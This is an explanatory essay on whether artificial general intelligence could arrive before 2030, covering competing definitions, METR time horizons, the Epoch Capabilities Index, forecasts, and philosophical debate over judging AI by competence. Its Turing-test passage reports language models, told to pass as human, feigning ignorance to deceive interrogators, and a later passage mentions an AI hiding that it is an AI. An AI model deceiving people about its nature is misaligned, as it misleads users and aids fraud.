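# Could artificial general intelligence arrive before 2030, and what would a human-equivalent but non-human AI be able to do?

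## What counts as AGI, and how progress towards it is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people do, at about the level of a capable person or better. It has no agreed exact definition, and published forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to mid-century and beyond. "Before 2030" means by 31 December 2029, about three years from December 2026.

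Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, for systems that could match the human brain in complexity and speed and replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation. In 2001 Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's article, suggested the same term to Ben Goertzel as the title of a book, which was published in 2007. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, where Legg now works, recounts this history. Legg and Goertzel did not define the term by comparison with the brain. They meant a machine that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, which does not specify which tasks or which people.

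### The main working definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". It doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, at what price, or how much work counts as "most". In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, again without setting a threshold for AGI (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*).

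A Google DeepMind team replaced the single threshold with a grid. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, grade systems by depth, meaning how well they perform compared with people, and by breadth, meaning how many kinds of task they cover. The depth scale has five rungs above "No AI":

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
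- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

The group of people a system is compared with depends on the task. For written English, it is adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level if it performs at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues consider "Competent AGI" the closest match to most earlier definitions and place OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at Virtuoso. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100%, and don't give an exact figure.

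The breadth scale is cruder, with only two values, narrow and general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers five grades of generality instead.

Another standard is based on psychologists' tests of human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten equally weighted domains, including mathematics, reasoning, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories. A score of 100% counts as AGI; GPT-5 scored 57%. The paper calls its target "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", since a well-educated adult lacks the expertise of a surgeon or a tax lawyer. Burnell and colleagues also use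 ten faculties, but they compare systems with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, and they report a profile across the faculties instead of a total score.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing survey of AI experts and experienced forecasters, uses a much more demanding definition. As given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, as of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the AI may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. It must also be on sale, so an unreleased model inside a laboratory would not count. A footnote to the same results describes the threshold differently, as beating top human performance on the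 vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and omits the cost limit.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, defines its milestones mostly by what an AI company would choose to do. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says a company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers may still be useful at that point, but they are worth less to the company than the AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of test to research in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where a company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group's last milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, which is what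 the group means by "AGI" when it forecasts a date.

| Definition | Reference person | Breadth | Cost limit | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter wording | "Humans", unspecified | Most economically valuable work | None stated | Not excluded |
| Competent AGI | Median adult who has the skill | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | None | Not required |
| Well-educated adult | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains, all at full marks | None | No |
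| LEAP | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Five times human labour | No |
| Automated Coder | A company's own software engineers | Software engineering | None stated, but the company weighs it | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The best human research team, without AI | AI research | None stated, but the company weighs it | No |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Top experts in each field | Virtually all mental tasks | None stated | No |

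### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical AI system released in 2028 would write software and prove theorems better than almost any specialist. It would match an average professional at other desk work, as long as the job could be done in a single session. But it would retain nothing from one week to the next, and running it would cost ten times as much as employing people to do the same work.

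An AI company might well give up its human engineers before it gave up this system, which would make the system an Automated Coder despite its price. It is harder to tell whether it is also a Superhuman AI Researcher, because research requires not only code and mathematics but also judgement that people build up over months of failed experiments. It is clearly not a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, it scores zero for storing long-term memories, which limits its total to 90%, short of AGI. It costs too much to meet the LEAP definition, and it would still fail at a lower price because it performs like an average professional, well below the required 90th percentile.

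It is unclear whether the system counts as AGI on the DeepMind grid. It reaches the median on most tasks, as Competent AGI requires. But Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality, and later list as an open question whether any particular task should be compulsory. OpenAI's charter is no easier to apply, because the answer depends on what share of economically valuable work consists of tasks the system does better than people.

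So two forecasters could agree on every fact about this system and still date AGI differently. One who defines AGI as the Automated Coder would say it arrived in 2028, while one who uses the LEAP definition would still be waiting for it, perhaps for another decade.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies a similar test to a claim people actually make, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it found that the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. The claim failed under graded levels, under psychological test batteries, and under François Chollet's approach, which measures how efficiently a system picks up unfamiliar skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking.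 A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are open to dispute. But the definitions measure different things, so whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which one is used.

### How a time horizon is measured

None of these definitions provides a measure that people can check every few months. Forecasters therefore use proxies, and the one they cite most is the time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method, which has four steps.

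1. Assemble tasks of very different lengths. The original 170 came from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Another, at 56 minutes, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another after inferring the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
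2. Time human experts on them. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and collected more than 800 attempts, 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where no one had been timed, researchers estimated it.
3. Let the AI attempt each task several times, and score each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task.

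The curve has this form:

P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit finds h and β for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

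Setting P to 0.8 in the same curve and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly two hours. The gap matters for anyone who wants to hand over work without checking it, and even an 80% success rate is a modest standard for that.

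A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which the AI usually finishes much faster when it succeeds. The 50% success rate is an average across such tasks, so the AI's chance on a particular one can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

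The comparison is also with capable people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it, and the AI's results were in line with the contractors' times. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents less than a day's work for an established employee.

The software time horizon also covers only one family of tasks. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. A model has no general time horizon, although headlines often treat the software figure as one.

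The measurements are less reliable for the longest tasks. When METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, 31 took eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable on that collection. Its update of 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*) adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America (2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

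*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, tested how much the results depend on METR's choices and carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

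However, tenfold increases in the time a task takes humans do not always add the same difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They found that difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

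### The Epoch Capabilities Index and effective compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, addresses a different problem, which is that no single benchmark, or standard test of AI, can track progress over several years. The leading models of 2026 all score nearly full marks on a test that separated the models of 2023, and the older models would have scored nearly zero on a test hard enough for 2026.

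Epoch gathers the scores of many models on dozens of benchmarks and fits one equation to all of them together:

expected score = σ(slope of benchmark · (capability of model − difficulty of benchmark))

Each model gets one number for its capability, and each benchmark gets two, one for its difficulty and a slope that describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. A computer searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared without having taken the same test, as long as other models link them. For example, if an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one both took a hard test, the fit can put all three on one scale. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

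The index ranks models against one another. Unlike the time horizon, it has no human baseline, so no score marks the level of a capable person. The ranking rests fairly directly on test results, but the distances between scores depend on the shape of the curve that Epoch chose, as does any claim that progress in points per year has doubled. Forecasters still find the index useful as a common scale. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, extrapolate how much faster AI makes software research with each additional ECI point.

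Effective compute measures what goes into making a model, whereas those two measures track what models can do. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Better algorithms get the same performance from fewer calculations, and effective compute counts that saving as if it were extra hardware. If a developer uses ten times as much computing, with methods that need a third as much for the same result, effective compute grows thirtyfold. Developers can count the calculations, but the saving from algorithms is an estimate and can vary with the task and the size of the model.

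### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast of AGI assigns probabilities to a range of dates, and its median is the date that AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after. Someone whose median is 2033 may still give AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2030. Cotra's prediction for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 used hours instead of dates. Its median was 24 hours, its 20th percentile about 15 and its 80th about 40, so Cotra saw about a one in five chance that the result would exceed 40 hours. The "median expert" in a survey is instead the respondent whose answer falls in the middle when all the answers are put in order.

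Many forecasts are also conditional on something else happening. LEAP's experts gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these chances by 80% makes them comparable with unconditional forecasts. The overall chance is then about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so the unconditional median falls later than 2050. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two separate questions.

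Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming that no one deliberately slows development by much. If governments imposed a long pause before then and no such system appeared in 2027, that would not show that the forecast was wrong.

Some forecasters expect AGI before 2030 because they think present trends will continue. Others expect it as early as 2027 or 2028 because AI is speeding up AI research. A third group expects it in the 2030s or later.

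## The argument for judging AI by competence and not by likeness to humans

Most working definitions of AGI set a level of achievement and leave open how a system reaches it. The argument for doing so has five steps:

1. AI affects work, science and safety through what it accomplishes.
2. Systems that work in very different ways can accomplish the same things.
3. An AI can therefore have these effects without resembling a person, so likeness to humans is not necessary.
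4. An AI can also resemble a person in manner while accomplishing little, so likeness to humans is not sufficient.
5. People who want to foresee the effects of AI should therefore judge it by its competence, meaning the range of things it can reliably accomplish.

On this view, the milestone that matters is human-equivalent AI, which matches what people can accomplish. It doesn't have to be human-like, that is, to think, learn, make mistakes or behave as people do.

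An AI system's competence limits the harm it could do, but the harm it actually does also depends on its tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure these tendencies separately from competence. Partial likeness to humans, such as a human style of conversation, is not sufficient for competence, though an exact copy of a person would be as competent as the original.

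### Turing's test and Marr's levels

The argument usually starts with the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed an imitation game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The messages are typed so that irrelevant differences don't affect the result. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

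Turing also saw that the game could be unfair to machines. A machine might lose because it does something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. Passing is therefore evidence of intelligence, but a machine that fails may still be intelligent.

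The game still rewards imitation, and *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) gives an idea of how much. The researchers recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system for five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. Three of the systems were large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The researchers told each LLM to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games they also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

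| System | Persona? | Games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

GPT-4.5 beat its human opponents when it used the persona, but lost almost two games in three without it. The persona changed the model's manner but did not make it better at mathematics or programming. GPT-4o did about as badly as ELIZA, although GPT-4o could write working software and ELIZA could do little more than rephrase what people typed.

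The interrogators' reasons fit this reading. They mentioned linguistic style and conversational flow far more often than knowledge or reasoning, which they tested in only 12% of games. Ignorance was among the more reliable signs of a human, so to win, a model had to appear less knowledgeable than it was. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. That ability is useful for fraud, but it is a poor proxy for general competence.

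The claim that different mechanisms can do the same job owes much to the neuroscientist David Marr. In 1982 he distinguished what a system computes, and why, from the procedure it follows and the hardware that runs it. For example, a person adding two numbers in decimal columns and a chip adding them in binary compute the same sum. But Marr thought that a full explanation of a system needs all three levels, so his distinction does not show that mechanism never matters.

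Burnell and colleagues cite Marr for their decision to score what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so. They think it likely that some aspects of human thought will prove irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems will have cognitive processes that people lack. But they take their list of abilities from research on people, so their framework could miss valuable abilities that people do not have.

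### The claim that AGI already exists

In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist made a much bolder argument in *Nature*. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current LLMs are already AGI. They start from the informal idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then consider clear cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles", to find out what general intelligence requires, instead of turning the informal idea into a precise definition.

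A pocket calculator lacks general intelligence despite its superhuman arithmetic. People have general intelligence, but no person has mastered every field or avoids all mistakes, so Chen and colleagues do not expect that of a machine either. They require breadth, meaning ability across areas such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in each.

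Chen and colleagues use three tiers of evidence, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues placed the best models of early 2026 in the middle tier. Few people ever reach the highest tier, so the researchers do not require it.

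Concluding from this evidence that a machine is intelligent is an inference to the best explanation, meaning that one accepts whichever explanation best accounts for everything observed. People infer that a colleague understands something from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside the colleague's head, and they grow more confident as examples accumulate. Chen and colleagues apply the same standard to machines and reply to many objections to doing so.

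One of those reasons is that LLMs lack agency. Chen and colleagues accept that the models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. They compare an LLM to an Oracle of Delphi that gives accurate answers but only when asked. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thought this reasoning far too quick. He considers it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them flexibly, and he thinks the oracle example is no argument against that view.

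The disagreement matters less if the question is what AI can accomplish. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) points out that agency can give AI systems capacities that passive systems lack. An oracle could answer an engineer's questions about a bridge, but it could not manage the project for six months. A test of competence that includes long projects will show that difference, whether or not one considers the oracle intelligent.

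Critics also object that LLMs have no body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would consider an alien who communicated only by radio, or a brain kept alive in a vat, intelligent. They add that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. As Conner noted, Hawking is a weak example because he had a body and had grown up using it. Daniel Story, another commenter, found a tension with the article's starting point, because if some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body, the alien may be intelligent and still fall short of AGI.

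*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) argues that humanity's most distinctive achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories, draw on embodiment as well as language, invention, complex inference and self-awareness. If so, a system without a body should fall short at such work, and competence tests could reveal the shortfall.

The objection that LLMs know "only words" is harder to dismiss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a thought experiment about an octopus that learns to imitate people's messages. It can make small talk, but it fails once a good answer depends on circumstances it cannot observe. Chen and colleagues answer that language is humanity's most powerful means of recording knowledge about reality, and that a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different.

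However, much useful knowledge is never written down. A participant in the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) said that law professors find LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. The participant's explanation was that the models learn from written opinions, which often leave out the real grounds for a decision. If so, this gap limits the models' competence as well as making them different from people, and cameras or other sensors would not remove it.

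Chen summed up the article's conclusion for Johnson: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". This conclusion requires that competence is the right test, that the breadth and depth of an individual person are the right threshold, and that current systems meet that threshold.

Someone can accept the competence test and still deny that AGI has arrived. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that it has not, because current systems are unreliable in new situations, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. They present these failings partly as a case against judging by behaviour, but each is something a system does badly, so a thorough test of competence would count it.

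### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that behaves correctly but has no intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. At each turn the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly like the current one and prints the next line. It would pass a one-hour Turing test, but all the intelligence in its answers would belong to the programmers.

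Nobody could build a lookup table that covers every possible conversation. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, a 100-word conversation would have 10^100 versions, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who raised the lookup-table objection to Chen and colleagues at Daily Nous, considers the size irrelevant. He argues that the mere possibility of such a machine proves that intelligence is more than behaviour.

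Maudlin also argues that a system's origin is legitimate evidence about whether it is intelligent. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but not after learning that many people have been working hard to make convincing imitations. Similarly, we can infer intelligence from human speech because the speaker has a human brain and upbringing. Maudlin would more readily infer intelligence in a silicon-based alien that had evolved than in a computer built by engineers.

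This is a serious problem for Chen and colleagues, who infer intelligence from behaviour. It doesn't weaken the competence argument, which isn't a claim about intelligence. If a lookup table contained the right treatment for every patient, it would cure as many people as a brilliant doctor.

The table also matters in practice because real tests cover only a small sample of tasks, and a system that has memorised answers can do well on the sample and fail elsewhere. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) illustrate this with addition in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. A model that has stored a huge list of sums is not competent at addition, because it cannot handle a sum that is not on the list, whereas a model that has learned a general procedure is competent even if no human adds that way. They call the refusal to credit such a model "mechanistic chauvinism". They hold that a model's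 inner workings matter as evidence of how far its ability extends, not as a test of how human it is.

### From test results to competence

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a given occasion, from competence, which is what it can do under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without being competent, while a nervous student who knows the material may perform badly. They argue that researchers readily suspect LLMs of performing well without competence, but seldom consider that an LLM might perform badly despite having it.

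They give several examples of failures that turned out to have other causes:

- Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models could tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities they gave to the two sentences than when they had to answer "1" or "2".
- In a study of deeply nested sentences, people outperformed language models. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received nothing. With a few examples in the prompt, the models matched or beat the people.
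- LLMs that solved puzzles about letter sequences did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One side took this as a failure of analogical reasoning. The other replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which LLMs did badly without a tool for running code.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two opposite errors in interpreting such results. People can see human qualities in a model too easily, or they can dismiss an ability because the model does not exercise it in a recognisably human way. The second error includes holding models to standards that people do not meet. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of demanding near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's slips as performance errors.

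An employer, though, needs more than competence under ideal conditions. A failure caused by an awkward format matters only if it persists in the product people use, since a better prompt or a calculator may fix it. Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, with its built-in tools, and testing it again on the actual work before deployment.

### Begging the question

Several critics accuse Chen and colleagues of assuming what they set out to prove. If a model of the world is just the ability to answer "what if" questions, then LLMs have one by definition. Ali Hasan objected at Daily Nous that this ignores John Searle's argument that a system could give all the right answers by following rules without understanding anything. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that the method itself is circular because it treats LLMs'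 language as a sign of thought, when engineers designed LLMs to produce language that looks like the product of thought.

Salvaggio's criticism works well against tests of conversation, but it is weaker when the answer can be checked outside the conversation. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The competence argument relies on such results and does not need to assume that the machine understands them.

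The same charge can apply to the critics. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people built LLMs and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. On this view, that mechanism already explains what the models do, so the explanation doesn't need to include intelligence. But every computer program has a mechanism that explains its output, so by this standard a program could count as intelligent only while its designers did not understand it. A complete neuroscience would also threaten the claim that people are intelligent. Marr's distinction can avoid this problem, because explaining how a procedure works does not rule out a true description of what it achieves.

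### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

Chollet objects, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. He defines intelligence as efficiency in learning, taking into account a system's prior knowledge, its experience and how far the new task departs from that experience. If two chess programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing equally well, but one needs 100 million practice games and the other 1,000, the second is far more intelligent by this definition.

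Chen and colleagues use chess for the opposite purpose, saying that someone who took ten years to become a master plays just as well as someone who took one year. Elisa Freschi replied at Daily Nous that the gap between a child and an LLM is too large for this comparison. A child learns a language from a tiny fraction of the text that an LLM needs, and Freschi thinks this suggests that the child recognises patterns in a way the LLM does not.

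How much it matters that an AI learns efficiently depends on the task. A developer can train a system once and then run any number of copies, so for familiar work, the amount of training it needed doesn't affect what it can accomplish. Efficient learning matters much more where examples are scarce, as with a new law, a company's unusual accounts or an unexplored research problem. Most professional jobs include some work of this kind, so a good test of competence has to include tasks that the system must learn on the spot, as the DeepMind levels do. Some forecasters expect AGI later because they think current AI learns too little on the job, but they can hold that view about timing and still judge AI entirely by competence.

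### Whether humans are the right yardstick

The philosopher P. D. Magnus makes a different complaint in *Turing cycles*, which is that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the second were just the first in a machine. People adopted "AGI" for something beyond ordinary AI, and they often use it interchangeably with superintelligence. Chen and colleagues separate the two, but their readers may still imagine the robots of science fiction. Magnus also doubts that human-level intelligence is a single thing, and sees it as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in their title is yes in one sense and no in another.

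Neither point counts against competence as the test. If human abilities are a tangle, the sensible response is to report them separately.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that AI should not be measured against humans. They deny that human intelligence is general. They say that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that people think of themselves as general because they cannot see their blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, who is hopeless against an ordinary chess program and so, in their view, is good at chess only by comparison with other humans.

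Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already rejected this line of argument. They say it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means success in every possible environment. They also say a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

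Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, an AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They expect specialised systems to achieve this, because a system with limited resources is better at predicting protein structures if it doesn't also have to fold laundry.

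Speed of learning is worth measuring, and the proposal rightly includes abilities that people lack. But its definition still measures AI against people, because it requires an AI to exceed them at everything they can do. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't specify which tasks count as useful. And speed alone is a poor guide to the level a system will reach, since a quick learner may stop improving early.

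Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns the point about tasks into mathematics. Majumdar defines a system's generality as its average score over a stated collection of tasks:

G = average of Π(τ, A; B), over tasks τ drawn from μ

A is the system, B is its budget of time, computing and other resources, Π is its score on a task, and μ is how often each kind of task comes up. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of tasks that fit into one session and 30% of those that last for weeks. The same system averages 88.5% if nine tasks in ten are short, but 62.5% if half are. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks and the budget, and that "human-level" does not specify them because people differ so much.

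Comparing AI with humans is still useful when the comparison is specific. To find out whether AI could replace a company's tax advisers, one has to compare it with them on the tasks they do and what they cost. The comparison is of little use for predicting the weather or the shapes of proteins, because no person could do that work unaided.

### Where likeness to humans still matters

People rely on likeness whenever they predict someone's mistakes. An employer who sees a candidate solve hard problems assumes that the candidate can also solve similar, easier ones. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that this assumption fails for AI because current systems may answer a question perfectly and then struggle with the same question reworded, whereas in people one skill often predicts similar skills. Likeness to humans is therefore a practical substitute for a great deal of testing.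 A law graduate who passes the bar exam can probably do many things that the exam leaves out, but an AI with the same score has to be tested on those things directly.

The same problem affects trust. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident verdicts. A newspaper that checked only the ratings might conclude that the model could replace its staff, and then trust it in cases where a careful person would have hesitated. More competence would help, particularly at recognising uncertainty, and an AI could acquire that without becoming human-like in other ways. Until it does, its users need to know how its judgement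 differs from theirs.

Some services depend on who provides them. Salvaggio contrasts writing code, where a working result is enough, with consoling a lonely person, and writes that "The machine can provide language but cannot provide presence." A study of police brutality raises a similar difficulty, since no model has been hit with a baton. Salvaggio offers no measurements to support the argument, and adds that a lonely user may feel consoled while becoming more isolated.

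Some counselling clients may want only a human manner, which GPT-4.5 could already imitate for five minutes. Others want to know that a person is listening or has lived through something similar, and a more competent AI still couldn't give them that. So an AI could do everything a counsellor does equally well and still be unable to take over the job, unless it hid that it was an AI.

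## The abilities of a human-equivalent but non-human system

An AI that accomplishes as much as a person need not have the same strengths. Its abilities would probably be uneven, far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others, a pattern researchers often call "jagged". Two published schemes for profiling an AI's abilities start from those that psychologists have found in people.

### Two ways to draw a profile

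Hendrycks and colleagues take their ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed the theory over more than a century by giving people many different tests and working out which scores rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. Each domain carries ten points, divided among narrower abilities. For instance, on-the-spot reasoning has four points for working out rules from examples, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people know, one for planning and one for adapting to a rule that nobody states. To test whether a system stores long-term memories, an examiner might ask it for the ending of a draft novel it read the day before. People can grade the answers by hand, so two graders may reach different totals.

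| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

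These appear to be the latest scores. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the scheme still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 figures.

The scale stops at the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult, so it can be used to identify where an AI falls short of people but not to measure how far it exceeds them. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, and a model that proves famous conjectures could not score higher.

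Aguilera Briones questions whether a test designed for people measures the same property in a machine. For example, a person repeating a list of words backwards has to hold the list in mind, but a language model still has the list in its input when it answers.

Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking, including how far to trust it) and executive functions such as planning. They add problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the basic faculties.

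Their evaluation has three steps. Researchers first test the system on private tasks that it cannot have seen in training. They then give a large sample of adults the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they work out what percentage of those adults the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles that might result:

- Below the human median in one or more faculties: the system is likely to struggle in at least some real situations.
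- Above the median in all ten: it is likely to perform well in many real situations.
- At the 99th percentile in all ten: it can match almost anyone in the sample at everything tested.

A system that outperforms 99% of people in nine faculties but only 30% in the tenth has a significant weakness. The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and good tests are scarce for half the faculties. In March 2026, when Google announced a competition to design such tests, Burnell and colleagues named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties with the largest gaps in testing.

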